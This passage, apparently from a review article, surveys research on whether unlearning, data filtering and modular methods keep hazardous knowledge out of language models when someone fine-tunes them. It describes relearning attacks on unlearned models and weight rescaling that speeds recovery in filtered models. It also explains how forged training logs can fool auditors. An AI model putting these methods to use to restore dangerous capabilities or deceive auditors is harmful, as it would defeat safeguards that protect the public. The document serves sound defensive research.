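### Does the text need to be about the same subject?

Few attackers would have 628 of the removed facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on public background text would restore the capability. They unlearned the WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then fine-tuned the models on a small amount of general text about related subjects. They checked beforehand that this text didn't directly answer any test question. The models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. With gradient ascent, an unlearning method that raises the model's loss on the forget set, the average grade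 rose from 1.27 before fine-tuning to 6.2 after it.

These grades probably exaggerate how much knowledge returned. They measure how well an answer responds to the question, and the unlearned models often wrote garbled text, so some of the improvement may just be a return to readable prose. Knowledge and fluency can recover separately. Hu and colleagues found that an RMU-treated model readily recovered on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion. When Łucki and colleagues searched for prompts that would defeat RMU, some restored most of the model's accuracy but left its writing unusable.

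To see why related text works, Hu and colleagues ran a toy experiment with first names. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". The model started producing "Mark" again, though the fragments didn't contain that name. The longest fine-tuning run brought the pair back every time if it had occurred seven times in each original list, but no run did if it had occurred only once. Fine-tuning on lists of women's names revived the pair 20 percent of the time, and fine-tuning on gibberish 9 percent. They conclude that relearning one fact revives others the model strongly associates with it.

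Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when fine-tuning brings back forgotten knowledge, the text's similarity in form to the forgotten material matters more than its similarity in subject. A text can be similar in both ways, as a list of women's names is to a list of men's names. They re-examined the BLUR benchmark, where text closer to the forgotten subject had brought back more of it. BLUR's texts differed in length, so one pass through a longer text gave the model more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed every text the same number of updates and compared the best score reached with each, most of the advantage disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored knowledge about Harry Potter about as well as text about the characters did.

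The main experiment used Llama-2-7B and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The researchers made the model unlearn ten of these authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. They fine-tuned one copy on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another copy on questions that asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same words. The same-wording questions brought back far more of the forgotten names. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions brought back none of the names, even though many of the questions contained them, while the same-wording questions brought names back after only a few updates.

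Unlearning seems to have mostly suppressed a stock phrase. Nearly every answer in the forget set began with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of those words more than that of the names that followed. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the unlearned model gave the right name about 90 percent of the time. Any fine-tuning that restores the phrase will therefore tend to restore the name.

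Refusal training did worse on this test than unlearning. Models that had learned to refuse, or to say that they didn't know, stopped giving the names sooner but recovered almost completely within a few steps. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO recovered less. NPO also did better than DPO in the Zephyr experiment.

TOFU tests knowledge of fictional writers that the model learned through fine-tuning, which is the kind of knowledge Deeb and Roger warn about. Yoon and colleagues did run one test on material from WMDP, using a few paragraphs of a biochemistry review and a handful of questions. They replaced the key terms in the original sentences with nonsense, and fine-tuning on the altered text restored almost all the answers. However, that text still named the enzyme the questions were about, so it was still partly on the subject. Sentence form clearly matters, but it is less clear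 that it matters more than subject for hazardous knowledge from pretraining. If it does, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't protect those models just by screening the customers' data for forbidden subjects.

### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

The stock-phrase explanation suggests that simply varying the wording of the forget set could help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions about the authors before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning with the varied questions, fine-tuning no longer brought any names back, and neither did supplying the opening of the answer. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it kept more of what it knew about the other authors.

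Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the weakness in the activations. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary a great deal along a few directions (the dominant components) and only slightly along many others (the minor components). Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. Fine-tuning then reversed much of that change, often over 90 percent, but far less of the change along the minor ones. Their analysis, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives

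share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a positive constant. Suppose some amount of fine-tuning reverses 90 percent of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only about 2 percent.

By the same formula, a hundred times as much fine-tuning would reverse 90 percent of that change too. Xiao and colleagues reply that updates from different examples tend to cancel out along minor components, so even very long fine-tuning wouldn't reliably rebuild what was there. Their argument concerns a simplified model, and their experiments tested only a bounded amount of fine-tuning.

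Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), takes the dominant components out of the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, which concentrates the treatment on the minor ones. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure of retraining on some facts and testing on others. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6 percent, the results were:

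| Treatment | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking, makes the outputs of certain sublayers orthogonal to their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique, removes the dominant components from the weight updates instead of from the loss.

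The best combination's final score was not far above guessing, and general knowledge fell only from 65.1 to 64.7 percent. This is a big improvement on the methods of 2024, though most of it came from CIR. Adding MCU alone to RMU made less than a point of difference, and adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered the final score by less than six points. The results support keeping unlearning away from the dominant components more strongly than they support MCU itself.

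RepNoise, an earlier defence, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make the model resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings against it and reached accuracy as good as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A method that withstands fine-tuning on a few hundred facts may still fail against someone who keeps adjusting the training settings.

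### Models that never trained on the material

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for much longer, on WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. The collection includes papers that the benchmark's developers used to write the questions, so it contains many of the answers, and a filtered model could improve simply by learning them. The runs lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, in two passes through the collection. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, the longest comparable runs in earlier work were 8 steps for Hu and colleagues, 1,570 for Deeb and Roger, and 3,000 for Łucki and colleagues.

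The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than circuit-broken versions of the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved resistance more than tenfold over existing methods applied after training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model increased its resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, at most.

Enough fine-tuning could still overcome resistance on this scale. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many groups could afford, although they would also need a large collection of suitable papers. Roland and colleagues cite this work when they warn readers to expect even filtered models to recover some of the capability if someone spends enough on data or computing power.

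O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, as did a version strengthened by disturbing the model's activations during training. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. This is the clearest contrast between absence and inaccessibility in any of these experiments, because the models had the same architecture and fine-tuning, and the text didn't contain the answers. A company that downloads a circuit-broken model and fine-tunes it on its own harmless documents may therefore remove the protection without meaning to.

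O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering protects precise knowledge better than behaviour. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt than the other.

### Models with removable modules

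GRAM puts restricted subjects into modules that the developer can delete, but the rest of the network also learns a little from the restricted text. Roland and colleagues therefore tested how much of the capability somebody could recover after the modules were deleted. For each restricted subject, they fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages and kept the best result from many passes over them. The passages contained about half a million tokens, roughly 1.3 percent of the original training text on that subject.

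GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. For comparison they also treated an ordinary model with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, and fine-tuning undid most of its effect. The smaller experiment on children's stories, with 128 passages per topic, shows the pattern in numbers. These are compute ratios, where 1 means that a model predicts the topic as well as a fully trained ordinary model:

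| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The passages came from the restricted topics, so the gains for filtering and GRAM could come from learning the material anew. Roland and colleagues also varied how often the shared core learned from restricted stories. GRAM's score after fine-tuning was 0.78 when the core never learned from them and 0.97 when it learned from every restricted batch.

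Both GRAM and filtering looked more robust as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, partly because the fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model. By the paper's figures, the sample equaled about a fifth of the original text on a subject for the smallest model and about 0.2 percent for the largest. The trend shows that a fixed amount of text restores less of the capability in a bigger model, but not that an attacker whose resources grew with the model would do any worse.

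### Which results can be compared

None of these experiments gave a filtered model and a refusal-trained model the same test of hazardous knowledge. The ten examples that undid RMU and the 10,000 steps that filtered models withstood aren't directly comparable, because the models, data and measures all differ. The safest comparisons are between treatments within one row of the table.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Fine-tuning data | Does it contain the answers? | Result | Comparable with |
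|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | RMU, NPO and refusal training, Zephyr-7B | 10 general biology examples | No | 61.6, 52.7 and 57.0 percent accuracy | Only within the row |
| Deeb and Roger | Three unlearning methods, mainly Llama 3 8B | 628 independent facts | No | Over 88 percent of the original's accuracy, for pretrained facts | Roughly with Xiao and colleagues |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU, MLP Breaking and additions, Llama-3.1-8B | Independent facts | No | 31.6 to 55.8 percent accuracy in cybersecurity | Roughly with Deeb and Roger, on a common measure |
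| Hu and colleagues | Gradient ascent and other unlearning methods, two models | Related public text | Not directly | Grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2 out of 10 (gradient ascent) | Not with any accuracy score |
| Yoon and colleagues | Unlearning and refusal training, Llama-2-7B | Same-author or same-wording questions | Names appear in the same-author set | Same wording revived more names | Only within the row |
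| O'Brien and colleagues, biology papers | Filtering and circuit breaking, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Yes, many | Filtering resisted longest | With the Wikipedia runs, on the same models |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Wikipedia | The same models | General encyclopaedia text | No | Circuit breaking undone, filtering unchanged | With the biology runs, on the same models |
| Roland and colleagues | GRAM, filtering and MaxEnt, 800 million parameters | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Same subject, no set questions | GRAM close to filtering, MaxEnt mostly undone | Only within the row |

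## Whether missing information is what makes recovery slow

Filtered models resist fine-tuning for longer than models treated after training. Advocates of absence say this is because a filtered model has to learn the knowledge from scratch. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the amount of information in a model's weights guarantees nothing about how fast the model will learn. They also claim that the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the best evidence for filtering, is an artefact of how those models' weights happen to be scaled.

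A developer about to publish weights needs to know which side is right. Thorough filtering should be enough if missing information is what makes recovery slow, but if the cause is something else, somebody may find an easy way to speed recovery up.

### Models with the same outputs

The most direct evidence for the information explanation comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. Korean stood in for the dangerous knowledge, so the English-only model was the reference model. (Lee and colleagues call it the oracle.)

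They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model. At each point in a text, both models give a probability to every possible next token. If the reference model's probabilities are p and the imitator's are q, the training minimised

Σ p · log(p/q),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The training text included Korean, so the imitator learned to be as bad at Korean as the reference model was. By the end this measure was close to zero.

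The imitator appeared to have forgotten Korean, because its outputs were like those of a model that had never seen any. But when the team fine-tuned both models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the reference model. It was faster at all ten learning rates they tried (the learning rate sets the size of each update).

A comparison network started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same reference model on the same text. It also matched the outputs almost exactly, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The same pattern appeared in an experiment where a 300-million-parameter model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Many unlearning methods aim for outputs like those of a model that never saw the material. These results suggest that a method could fully achieve this and still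 leave the capability easy to restore.

### Unlearning, then distilling

A developer who already had a reference model would simply publish it, so Lee and colleagues asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. They used gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to make a model unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate it, a process called distillation. The student can learn only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show much of the unwanted skill.

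The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They were less resistant to relearning when unlearning had worked poorly on their teachers. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU student was less resistant than the MaxEnt student. The RMU teacher had 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the MaxEnt teacher.

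The unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to label all of it. The drawback is that training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues devised Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again from random weights. The damaged weights are

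θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random numbers like those used to start a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the result is a new random network. The team often used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which keeps 40 percent of each weight and adds a little noise. They then repaired the damaged model by training it to imitate the undamaged unlearned one, usually until it had regained 95 percent of that model's performance on the retained skills.

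More damage made the model slower to relearn, but repairing it took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute that retraining would take. This is in addition to the compute used to train the original model, so a developer who hasn't started pretraining would still do better to filter the data.

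UNDO's results are weaker on a realistic model. With Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, it slowed relearning in every configuration tested, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team could distil on only 300 million tokens, about 0.015 percent of Gemma's training data, so they had to keep the damage mild, at α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, the repaired model's general knowledge was no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues expect that a large developer with the original data would avoid this problem, but the evidence that UNDO can match filtering comes from models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

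These experiments fit the information explanation well, and so does Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. But the experiments don't isolate information as the cause, because a random start removes the Korean and also changes everything else about the weights, including how strongly they respond to further training.

However, Lee and colleagues found that UNDO can work with β at 0, when the only damage is shrinking every weight by the same factor. Shrinking destroys no information, because anyone who knows the factor can reverse it. Any loss of information in that case must come from the repair.

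### Same function, different speed

Rosati and colleagues start by defining recovery time. An attack protocol fixes which weights somebody trains, on what data, with which algorithm and with what size of update. If θ is the published model and A the protocol, the recovery time is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest number of updates after which the expected loss is at most ε,

where ε is the loss that counts as success. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. A developer would like a guarantee that τ is at least some number B for every protocol in a broad family. Rosati and colleagues ask whether the developer could calculate B from mutual information alone, and they answer that this is impossible.

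Their argument relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is a·b·x. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every x. Somebody who has either pair can calculate the other, so both reveal exactly the same things about the training data. But they respond differently to training. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so a small update changes the product a·b by an amount proportional to

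a² + b².

This is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so at the same learning rate, the first update moves the second model's output about fifty times as far.

Large networks also allow changes of this kind, which change the weights but not the outputs. A guarantee based only on information gives the same B for every version of a model, so B can't exceed the recovery time of the version that recovers fastest. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can switch to a faster version before fine-tuning.

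Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, reach a compatible result by another route. Instead of counting the updates needed to reach a threshold, they add up the model's excess error over the whole course of relearning. For a convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, they prove that this total is at most

(λ_max / λ_min) · (starting loss − lowest possible loss),

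where λ_max and λ_min are the curvatures of the loss in its steepest and flattest directions. Neither factor refers to information. The bound says how slow relearning could be at most, though, and a developer wants to know how slow it must be at least.

### A model with one weight

A second way to separate information from speed is to change only the order of training. Rosati and colleagues use a model with a single weight θ, which is also its output, and the loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the label. The weight starts at 0. The training set has one harmful example, whose label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and some safe examples labeled 0.

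Suppose there are two safe examples and the step size is 0.5, so each update moves the weight halfway to the current label. If the harmful example comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5Y, and the safe examples pull it back to 0.25Y and then 0.125Y. If the harmful example comes last, the weight stays at 0 for two steps and ends at 0.5Y. In both cases the sign of the weight gives the label, so both models hold one full bit of information about it.

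Somebody then fine-tunes each model on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.5, until the loss is 0.01 or less. Each update halves the distance to the label, which divides the loss by four. The last row of the table shows a model whose developer filtered out the harmful example, leaving the weight at 0.

| Training | Final weight | Information about the label | Starting loss | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
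|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example first | 0.125Y | 1 bit | 0.383 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Harmful example last | 0.5Y | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Harmful example filtered out | 0 | 0 bits | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

Of the two models with the same information, the one trained on the harmful example early takes three updates to recover and the other takes two. The filtered model also takes three, so in this example removing the information slows recovery no more than training on the harmful example early does.

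The differences here come entirely from the starting loss, since every model learns at the same rate. An attacker could also skip the fine-tuning and read the label from the sign of the weight, however small later training had made it. This assumes exact arithmetic, as rounding could eventually erase the sign. Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect of order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They varied when the model trained on a target task but kept the amount of that training the same. Recovery was generally faster when the target training had come later, most clearly when it came near the end of a run on classifying news stories. They didn't measure how much information those models held.

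### No information and one update

Rosati and colleagues also describe a model that has no information about the harmful task and recovers in one update. The input X is +1 or −1, the right answer Y equals X, and the model's output is a·X. The developer publishes the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time.

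Perfect filtering could produce this model. Suppose a separate set of weights handles useful tasks and trains only on safe data, while the parameter *a* stays at 0. Then no weight depends on the harmful data, and training *a* later doesn't affect the useful part of the model.

With a second weight, recovery can be immediate or impossible, depending on the starting weights. If the output is a·b·X, setting (a, b) to either (0, 1) or (0, 0) gives an output of 0, and neither setting contains any information about the answer. From (0, 1), one update of size 1 reaches (1, 1), which is perfect. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves. A developer who knows only that the information is zero therefore can't tell whether recovery would take one update or never happen.

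Results from a real network match the theory's prediction. Rosati and colleagues attached a small trainable part to a frozen copy of Pythia-160M, set it to output nothing useful, and varied the scale of the signal reaching it. In every version, the relevant activations contained zero information. At full scale, the model typically reached 70 percent accuracy at classifying news after one update. At one-fiftieth of that scale it took about 306 updates, and at slightly smaller scales it did not reach 70 percent within 500. However, a larger learning rate exactly cancels the effect of a smaller scale, so scaling alone would not stop anyone who tuned the learning rate.

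The proof is sound, but its examples are very different from virology. The model that recovers in one update receives the answer as its input, so the attacker has to supply only the rule that connects input to output. Dangerous knowledge includes many facts that don't follow from a simple rule. If a model's weights contain no information about a thousand such facts, fine-tuning can teach it only the ones that the fine-tuning data reveal, no matter how the weights are scaled. Missing information therefore sets a minimum on what an attacker must already have, but not on the number of updates. O'Brien and colleagues expect the cost of collecting good data to be the main obstacle for attackers, because running a few thousand more updates costs very little.

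### The test on the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then tested two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They rescaled some of each model's weights without changing its answers. This needed no data or training.

They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, in one pass of 293 updates, and kept 100 questions for testing. They did this three times for each version of the models, with the training questions in a different order each time. The table gives averages.

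| Model | Accuracy on training questions (percent) | Accuracy on held-out questions (percent) | Median updates to reach 60 percent on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model fully caught up with the unfiltered one. On the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6. The remaining gap is six answers out of 100, and the filtered model's score varied by about five points between runs, so the test can't show whether the gap is real.

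Rosati and colleagues did not rescale the unfiltered model, although rescaling speeds up learning. By their own argument, a fair comparison uses the fastest version of each model, and the unfiltered model might again have learned faster if it had been rescaled too. They also used plain gradient descent with a single learning rate. Their theory of rescaling applies exactly to that algorithm, and they acknowledge that others need a separate analysis.

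The slowed unfiltered model is weaker evidence than it first appears. An unfiltered model has nothing to recover, and O'Brien and colleagues measured this one at 52.8 percent on the full benchmark before any fine-tuning. After 293 updates, the slowed version scored 42.7 percent on the held-out questions. Unless those questions were unusually hard for it, fine-tuning made the model worse, which looks more like damage from badly scaled updates than slow recovery.

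Because the fine-tuning used the benchmark's own questions, some of the filtered model's improvement on the held-out questions may come from learning to guess better. Before fine-tuning, it scored 49.1 percent on the questions that can be guessed from the options alone, compared with 73.3 percent for the unfiltered model.

The longest of the 2025 runs on biology papers had about 34 times as many updates, and nobody has reported how rescaling affects runs of that length. Missing information also remains the simplest explanation for why fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't change the filtered models' scores.

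Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may have "little to no" effect on resistance after accounting for rescaling. The evidence is too weak to support that, but their more cautious conclusion, that missing information alone doesn't guarantee slow recovery, is well supported. O'Brien and colleagues had similarly warned that a different kind of tampering might recover more from their models than the tampering they tested.

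### Slower recovery without less information

Rescaling tests how fast one model can be made to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead compared models trained in different ways and found that absence alone doesn't determine the speed of recovery. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical documents, a fifth of all tokens, from the training data. They trained most of their models normally on what was left. For others, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to take one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

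They measured how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such text as well as a model trained without a filter. They also searched for the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest on each model. The figures below are for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters. Medical task loss is relative to the unfiltered model's, and it rises as a model assigns less probability to correct answers in medical tests.

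| Treatment | Medical task loss before fine-tuning | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed about twenty times as much text to recover as the model with document filtering alone. Missing information does not easily explain this difference. The suppressed model had trained on medical documents that the filtered model never saw, so its weights hold more information about those documents, even though it was trained to predict them badly.

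A high starting loss doesn't explain slow recovery either. The model treated with RMU started out even worse at medicine but needed only a small fraction of the text to recover. In another experiment, on 113-million-parameter models, Glarou and Jaggi changed how the training algorithm kept track of past updates. One version raised the loss on medical text by 10.99 and the other by 0.47, but the two models were almost equally resistant to fine-tuning.

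Rosati and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. After they trained it to classify news and then scrubbed two of the topics, the model needed about 252 updates to relearn them. A copy that had never trained on the task needed about 75, though it was much worse at the topics the scrubbed model had kept. In a single run, a rescaling that changed none of the scrubbed model's answers cut the updates it needed to recover from 280 to 25. They tried three learning rates, and the highest worked best for both versions, so a wider search might have narrowed the difference.

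Glarou and Jaggi's measure may reflect style as well as knowledge. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how such papers are written, which would help explain why a filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens to recover, about the length of a novel. After longer fine-tuning, the token-filtered model had become as resistant as the suppressed one on medical questions. Even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount for an attacker. The team didn't try rescaling, so some of the added resistance may be as easy to remove as it was in BERT-Tiny.

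### An experiment that could decide

The most useful next test would give every model the same chance to learn fast. Researchers could take the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model and a circuit-broken version of the unfiltered one, so that both start with low scores, and search for the best rescaling, algorithm and learning rate for each. They would then fine-tune both on biology papers for at least 10,000 updates and test them with questions that have no answer options. If the filtered model still took many times as long to learn, even with its best settings, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured would be more than an artefact of scaling. If the gap closed, Rosati and colleagues' argument would hold for these models as well as for guarantees. O'Brien and colleagues have published the models, so any group with the hardware could run this test.

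To separate the effect of missing information from other differences between models, researchers could teach a model two sets of invented birthdays during pretraining, make it unlearn both, and fine-tune one copy on one of the sets. They could fine-tune another copy on a third, equally hard set that the model had never seen. Both copies start with identical weights, so rescaling should affect them about equally. If the old birthdays came back much faster than the model learned the new ones, the difference would show how much the remaining information speeds up recovery.

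## How each target can be verified

Recovering a capability once is enough to refute a claim that a model lacks it, can't access it or won't use it, as long as the recovery method didn't supply the knowledge itself. Failed attempts can't prove such a claim, and they limit how wrong it could be only for attempts of the same kind.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection of harmful requests, and the model declines them all. If the model would comply with a share p of the collection, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5 percent once p passes 0.3 percent. The auditor can be fairly confident that the model complies with fewer than three in a thousand of those requests. The result gives little evidence about how the model responds to requests in another language, or to someone who rewords a single request until it works.

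The checks an auditor can run depend on their access. A customer can usually only send prompts. Someone with the weights can also read activations and fine-tune the model, but only the developer can grant access to the training data.

### Why the weights can't prove absence

Inspecting a model's finished weights can't, in general, prove that no hazardous document contributed to them, though this would be the most direct proof of absence. The reason, shown in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), is that different datasets can produce the same weights.

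Training processes examples in batches and averages their effects, so different batches can change a model's weights in the same way. In a model with one weight, for example, a hazardous paper might raise the weight by 4 and a recipe might lower it by 2, so a batch containing both would raise it by 1. A batch of two harmless documents, with effects of +3 and −1, would also raise it by 1. Nobody could tell from the new weight which batch the developer had used.

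Training records have a similar weakness. A developer can log each batch, the settings and the weights after every step, and an auditor can then rerun some of the steps. Rounding differs a little between machines, so the auditor has to accept a step that comes close enough:

‖w_next − g(w, batch)‖ ≤ ε.

Here w is the logged weights before the step, w_next is the logged weights after it, g(w, batch) is the result the auditor gets by rerunning the step, and ε is the tolerance. A dishonest developer could replace every logged batch containing a document they claim not to have used with another batch that has nearly the same effect. The model wouldn't change, and the log would still pass. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

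One test of forging used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To hide the use of one image, the forger drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch that best reproduced the logged training step. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about 10⁻⁶. Large batches make forging easier because their averages are all close to the average for the whole dataset.

Later work suggests that a careful auditor could often catch a forger. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data could serve as a substitute for a given example. Under some assumptions about the model, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

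ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter cuts this bound by a factor of 100,000. Ordinary data would almost never fall in so small a region, so a forger would need strange data, which statistical tests might expose. Dixit and colleagues also cite a study by Suliman and colleagues, who found that forged batches typically cause larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does.

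These results are compatible because whether a forgery passes depends on the tolerance. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, reports that forged records reliably passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³. A stricter auditor would catch more forgeries but might also reject genuine logs if the original hardware's results weren't exactly repeatable.

Forging is also a bigger problem for privacy than for dangerous capabilities, because identical weights are equally dangerous whatever data produced them. Hiding a whole subject would probably be much harder than hiding one image. Based on the figures O'Brien and colleagues give for their pretraining run, each batch would have contained nearly 300 documents that their blocklist flagged. A forger would have had to replace practically every batch with substitutes that all lacked the subject.

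### Checking the process instead

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can support is that they followed a particular procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check this. One way to check is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that a computation ran as described. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning and is designed to resist forging, but it leaves approximate unlearning for future work. Methods such as NPO and RMU are approximate because they adjust an existing model instead of retraining it.

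For a filtered model, an auditor can examine the filter. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98 percent of relevant documents in tests, but those tests drew on the same kinds of sources as the blocklist itself. Reading a random sample of the documents the filter kept would be a more independent check. The blocklist kept about 375 million of the dataset's roughly 410 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of the kept documents and found nothing hazardous could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent were hazardous, but that could still be over 110,000 documents.

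The auditor can also compare the model with a reference model. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same design, which shows how much knowledge the filter removed. To measure how much is left, they would have needed a model known to have none of that knowledge, which only a perfect filter could have produced. They used chance-level performance as a substitute.

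Reference models are also expensive to train. Each run took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the computing contract for all of the project's pretraining cost $476,000. Training one at the scale of a leading model would cost far more, so a developer would probably have to rely on smaller versions.

Anyone with the weights can also run Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some of the removed facts and then asks it about other, unrelated removed facts. If the model answers correctly, that is evidence against absence. Failing to answer doesn't prove absence, because the developer could have hidden each fact separately. Even a model that truly lacks the facts might relearn them quickly.

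### What a probe can establish

Probes are the main test of inaccessibility. If a probe trained on the model's activations for some questions can predict the answers to unrelated ones, the activations must contain information about those answers, although the model itself may be unable to use it. A failure shows only that this type of probe, trained on that much data at that layer, could not find such information.

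If a linear probe succeeds, the model almost certainly contains the knowledge in a simple form, but a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. A failed nonlinear probe is stronger evidence, provided the probe had enough training data.

The free-writing probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues are even harder to defeat, so it would be stronger evidence if they failed to recover the material. If they do recover it, they may have learned some of the answers from their own training examples, which makes the result harder to interpret without a comparison model that never saw the material.

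### A test of recognition

In September 2026, Dingeto proposed the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), based on the Concealed Information Test that police sometimes use. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger physical response to the true one. PIR looks for a similar difference between the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the wrong ones.

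The model processes a question with its options, and the researcher records the activations at the last token of each option. PIR uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. From these it computes

w = average of (x_correct − average of x_decoy),

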